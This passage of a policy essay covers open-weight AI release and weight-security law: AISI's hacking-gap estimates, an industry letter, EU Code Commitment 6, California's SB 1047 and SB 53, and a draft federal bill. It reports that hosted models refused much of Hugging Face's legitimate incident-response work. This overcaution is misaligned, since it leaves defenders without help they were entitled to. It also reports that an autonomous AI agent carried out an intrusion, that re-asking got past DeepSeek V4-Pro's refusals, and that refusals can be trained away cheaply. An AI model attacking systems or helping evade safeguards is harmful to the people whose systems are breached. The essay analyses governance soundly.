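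AISI considered the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer of them and the simulations had no active defenders. It also warned that the estimate does not predict how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had measured. On the other hand, it had made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models. The estimate covers only hacking, but AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar gap of four to eight months for AI in general, based on outside data.

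The critics had expected open models to take longer to catch up. In 2024 MIRI roughly estimated a gap of two years, and Withers thought the gap might widen as training grew more expensive and labs more secretive. Neither was looking at hacking in particular, but the gap has turned out to be shorter than they expected. At four to seven months, it is shorter than the NTIA's own inquiry, so waiting for evidence is riskier than it looked in 2024. An American release restriction would also be less useful, because the leading open models AISI tested came from China, and the NTIA had said that restrictions would depend heavily on other countries adopting similar ones.

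The hospital's position has changed too. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only occasionally, and that asking again got past the refusals. A long attack attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At that last price, an attacker can afford many failed attempts, even with a weaker model.

### The letter of July 2026

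On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter that Meta joined. Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation, Palantir and the security company CrowdStrike also signed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not. Their absence doesn't show that they wanted a ban, and Anthropic's chief executive had said he did not support one.

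The signatories conceded that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they still opposed prohibition. Like Meta in 2024, they argued that relying solely on closed models is not inherently safe, because such models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They added that concentrating AI in a few closed models creates single points of failure.

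MIRI had said almost the opposite, that weights are safer in fewer places. Both can be right, because extra copies help if a provider goes down or cuts off its customers but also make it easier for someone to steal the file. The letter neither asks for a legal duty to prevent such theft nor objects to one. The signatories accepted that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models raise legitimate concerns, and they wanted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to deal with them. They said this while defending distillation as a normal technique, so it falls well short of endorsing a security mandate.

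The open-source groups' most practical claim was that defenders need models about as capable as the ones attackers use. Hugging Face had just had an experience that tested this claim.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

That month Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out an entire intrusion into its systems, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The models turned out to be OpenAI's. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying that they included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released.

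To work out what had happened, Hugging Face had to feed a model large quantities of real attack commands. Fortune reported that the company first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the hosted models' guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Using AI, it finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, and no stolen credentials or attack data left its premises. In 2024, the NTIA had listed among the benefits of open models that they let defenders work on sensitive data without sending it to another company.

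So the signatories were right that an open model can help a defender when closed models refuse. The case gives less support to their claim about comparable abilities. On AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models, and one of the attacking models was more capable than anything OpenAI had released. Hugging Face managed with a weaker model because reading logs is easier than breaking into a system, and because the model complied with its requests. A closed provider could have partly met the need by lifting its guardrails for vetted defenders, but the data would still have had to leave the company.

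The refusals also count against the argument Hugging Face made in 2024. It said then that open weights could be riskier than a hosted model if the hosted model's safeguards withstood basic evasion. In 2026 those safeguards were strong enough to stop a company with a legitimate purpose. Determined criminals would have tried harder to trick the models than Hugging Face presumably did, but some would have failed, and they could also have used GLM-5.2.

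## Whether security laws conflict with open release, and why Meta refused the EU code

The European Union already mandates security for the weights of some AI models. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. By default, this class includes any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta published in July 2024, took almost four times as many. The Act's preamble lists leaks, theft and unauthorised release among the dangers, and gives securing the weights as one form of protection.

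The Act is more lenient towards open-source models in some respects. A company that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence need not keep the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that models with systemic risk lose this exemption. The security duty applies only to those models, so releasing a model openly never removes the duty. Llama might not have qualified as open source anyway, because its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and the European Commission's guidelines rule out such restrictions.

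Article 55 doesn't forbid publishing weights, but it doesn't specify when the duty to protect them ends. Taken literally, it would require a company to keep protecting weights that anyone can download.

### Commitment 6 of the code

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, deals with this problem by turning the security duty into a list of steps under Commitment 6. A company that signs must name the attackers it means to stop. These have to include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and anyone else it expects to attack, which for the leading labs would presumably include states. The minimum is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. The company then adopts the security measures in the code's appendix, or others that achieve the same ends, and can phase them in as the model becomes more capable. It also has to tell the AI Office,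 the Commission's regulator for these models, how far its measures match guidance such as RAND's report.

Two limits on the duty matter to open-weight developers. It lasts only until the model's weights are "publicly available for download or securely deleted", and a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model anyone can already download.

The exemption applies the idea of marginal risk to theft, since a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than a free one. The leading open models are only months behind closed ones in AISI's hacking tests, so a closed model might become exempt within a year or so without its owner publishing anything. The exemption includes no method for comparing two models with different strengths, such as when one is weaker overall but better at breaking into computers. One company's careless release can also relieve every developer with weaker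 models of the duty.

As worded, the duty would also end if a thief posted the weights online, as someone did with LLaMA. There would be nothing left to guard by then, so this result is reasonable even though it sounds perverse.

### Meta's refusal

On 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the code, Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced on LinkedIn that the company would not sign it. He wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He said Meta refused because the code created legal uncertainties for model developers and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act. He also cited a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses asked the Commission to delay the Act, and said he shared their worry that over-reach would hold back AI in Europe.

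Kaplan didn't mention weight security or any other measure in the statement. He had said in February that Meta would not sign the draft as it then stood, and complained that its requirements were unworkable. Meta does not appear to have ever given the duty to protect weights as a reason for refusing to sign.

Open-weight developers could also object to other parts of the code. It asks signatories to keep assessing a model's risks after release, and to update their report to the AI Office if, for example, further training changes what the model can do. For its most capable models, a company must normally send an updated report at least every six months. These duties are harder for a company whose model runs on other people's machines than for one that can see how customers use its servers, although the code accepts substitutes such as watching code repositories and social media. If the risks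 become unacceptable, the expected responses include restricting use and withdrawing the model from the market, and a developer can't do either to copies it has given away.

The copyright chapter imposes other burdens, such as obeying websites' machine-readable opt-outs from text collection. Authors were suing Meta over its training data, which gave it a reason to resist that chapter that was unrelated to open weights.

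Other companies' choices suggest that Commitment 6, the weight security duty, was not the obstacle. Mistral, a French developer known for its open-weight models, signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI, which had published the weights of an older Grok model, signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Commitment 6. It called the copyright provisions over-reach.

On this one subject, the code gives a publisher of weights more certainty than the Act does, because it explicitly ends a signatory's security duty when the weights are published. Article 55 of the Act, which is all Meta has to rely on, contains no such provision. The Commission is unlikely to insist that Meta secure weights that are already public, and Meta could use the code's reasoning in its defence. Still, legal uncertainty is an odd reason for Meta to refuse a code that reduces that uncertainty here.

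### What Meta still owes

Meta must still comply with the Act despite refusing to sign the code. Providers can show compliance by other means, but in its guidelines the Commission expects those who don't sign to compare their own measures with the code's and explain the gaps. They can also expect more requests for information.

The Commission could do little about a company that fell short until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's timetable. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025, including the older Llamas, have until August 2027 to comply.

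Recalling an open-weight model would remove little more than the official download page. This gives regulators a reason to intervene before publication, while their powers can still have some effect.

Meta's situation has also changed since Kaplan wrote. In 2025 its best models would soon be public, so it would have had to guard them only briefly. Muse Spark's weights, however, remain private. If Meta offers a closed model of that size in Europe, it must meet the full security duty for as long as the model stays ahead of open models.

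### California's SB 1047

American open-weight developers' biggest fight was over SB 1047, a California bill that the legislature passed in August 2024. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. Three of its provisions concerned model weights.

The security clause required developers to take reasonable precautions against unauthorised access to the model, including by sophisticated attackers. That part is a mandate to secure model weights. But the clause also covered misuse and "unsafe post-training modifications", which a developer cannot prevent once other people have the weights.

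The bill's shutdown clause required developers to be able to turn off their models. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in Fortune that people would hesitate to build on an open model if its developer might have to delete it. This was a serious objection to the bill's early wording, but before passing the bill, the legislature limited the clause to models and derivative models that the developer controlled. Developers therefore no longer had to be able to shut down copies on other people's computers.

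The provision on derivative models was harder to comply with. Before releasing a model, the developer had to take reasonable care to prevent it and its derivatives from causing critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from attacks on infrastructure. The developer could not release the model if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. Responsibility passed to someone who altered the model only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million on further training. Removing a model's refusals costs a tiny fraction of that, so the original developer would have had to plan for what almost anyone might do with the model.

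Meta told the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would discourage open release by holding developers responsible for other people's use of their models. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its own models, raised similar concerns. Wiener could fairly reply that the bill required only reasonable care. But nobody knew what reasonable care meant for a model whose safeguards a stranger can remove in an afternoon, and a company might well have kept its weights private to avoid becoming the first test case in court.

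Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models for their size and cost without considering how people used them. He did not pass judgment on the security clause in his veto message, and the bill's opponents had mostly criticized other provisions.

### SB 53

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which must describe the company's cybersecurity practices for protecting "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer. Meta had used nearly the same phrase when it accepted the White House commitments. The law has no shutdown clause and does not make a developer responsible for models that others derive from its own. A Meta spokesperson called the law a positive step towards balanced regulation.

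That reaction is probably the best evidence that Meta can tolerate legislation on weight security, though SB 53 requires little. It sets no minimum level of protection, so a company can comply by publishing a modest plan and following it. The attorney general can seek at most $1 million per violation. A developer must report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, so that provision would not require a company to tell the state that a foreign intelligence service had stolen a frontier model if nobody was hurt.

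New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them with California's because all three concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Ziosi (2026) argued in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. For the security of model weights, the most important choice may be whether officials ever check that a company follows its own framework.

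### The SAFE AI Act draft

In November 2026 Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined a federal bill called the SAFE AI Act. A discussion draft followed. One criticism of the draft is that it would require a company to get the government's permission to publish a model.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, described a somewhat different arrangement, in which government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. They attributed the requirement for approval before release to a rival bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act.

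The difference is that if officials do nothing, a developer has to wait under a licensing law but can go ahead where officials only have the power to block a release. On this account the criticism is too strong, but it may prove right in practice. If a company can't publish until the evaluators have finished, slow evaluators have the same effect as a refusal. Hashim and colleagues give no deadline for the tests. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026) promised "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" in the sponsors' statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, but the statement gives no deadline either.

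Neither account mentions open weights or a duty to protect weights from theft. Both describe a release restriction that would apply to open and closed models alike. It would still restrict open models more, because officials who doubted a model's safety could let a company host it and see what happened, but they would not have that option if the weights were released for download.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues don't say whether this liability covers models that someone else has altered. If it does, the draft would bring back the hardest part of SB 1047. The sponsors are still asking for comments, and most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months.

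### One model under four texts

Suppose a large American company trains a model that exceeds every threshold and is better than anything available for download. The company has signed the EU code and plans to offer the model in Europe. It keeps the weights private for a few months, then publishes them. A stranger spends a few hundred dollars on further training to remove the model's refusals.

| Stage | EU Act and code | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | SAFE AI Act draft, as reported |
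|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Protect the weights | Protect the weights; be able to shut the model down | Follow a published plan for protecting the weights | Possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Held privately | Same | Same | Same | Government tests before internal use |
| Published | Security duty ends; report on risks due by release | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Plan no longer covers these weights; report on the model due | Government tests first and can block release |
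| Altered by a stranger | Company keeps monitoring risks; stranger has no duties | Company must have taken reasonable care in advance | No specific duty | Company's liability unclear |

In the EU, someone who alters an open-weight model becomes a provider with their own duties only if the alteration uses more than about a third of the original training compute. An alteration costing a few hundred dollars falls far below that threshold.

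The rules about release and later use, in the bottom two rows, are the obstacles to publishing. The security duties in the top two rows cost the company money but don't prevent it from publishing, with the possible exception of SB 1047's muddled clause on misuse.

### If theft is intolerable, how can publication be acceptable?

A law that requires developers to secure model weights but lets them publish those weights can be consistent, yet the reasons for it can also support limits on open release that its supporters don't want. If a model is so dangerous that the state must force its owner to secure it, it seems strange to let the owner give it to everyone, including people who would otherwise try to steal it.

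Companies with a lot to lose from theft evidently don't see a contradiction. OpenAI and Google signed Nvidia's July letter defending open weights within days of its publication, according to Techdirt, which left Anthropic as the only leading lab that had not signed.

The usual reply is that theft and publication happen in different circumstances. A company can test a model before publishing it, warn the makers of vulnerable software, and decide against release if the results are bad. A thief may take a half-finished model that nobody has tested. Theft also gives one adversary an ability that its victims lack and may not know about, while publication gives defenders the same ability.

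How far this works depends on why the theft would have been so bad. Suppose a model is unusually good at finding flaws in common software. A state that steals it in January can break into systems worldwide before anyone else knows the flaws exist. If the developer spends the next six months using the model to get those flaws fixed and then publishes it, the state gains much less by downloading it than it would have by stealing it, because most of the danger came from having the model first. In this case it makes sense to demand strict security in January and allow publication in July.

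A model that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen is dangerous even when everyone has it. Giving it to hospitals and health agencies doesn't cancel out the harm of giving it to a murderous amateur, because one person can start an outbreak faster than anyone can develop and distribute a vaccine. Publishing such a model is worse than having a state steal it, because a state has reasons to keep the model to itself and can be deterred from using it. Testing helps only if the company, or someone with authority over it, is willing to withhold the model based on the results.

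Many cases will fall in between, where defenders can use the model but can't fix what it finds quickly enough. Suppose an open model could rediscover the weaknesses behind the NSA's December warning about cryptography. Every bank could use it to learn that its encryption needed replacing, but replacing it might take years, and anyone who had been storing the bank's traffic could start reading it at once.

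The reply also assumes that a thief keeps the stolen model private. The person who put LLaMA on 4chan didn't, and a leak of that kind has the drawbacks of both theft and open release, because everyone gets the model before anyone has finished testing it.

A security mandate could put real pressure on publication in one place, the report that the EU code requires companies to send to the AI Office. In it, a company has to state which attackers it is protecting the model against and justify its claim that the model's risks are acceptable. A developer that has described theft by criminals as a catastrophe will have to explain, in the same document, why it is safe to let those criminals download the model. It may have a good answer, such as that the flaws are fixed or that an equally capable model is already public, but without one, its own security plan is the best argument against the release.
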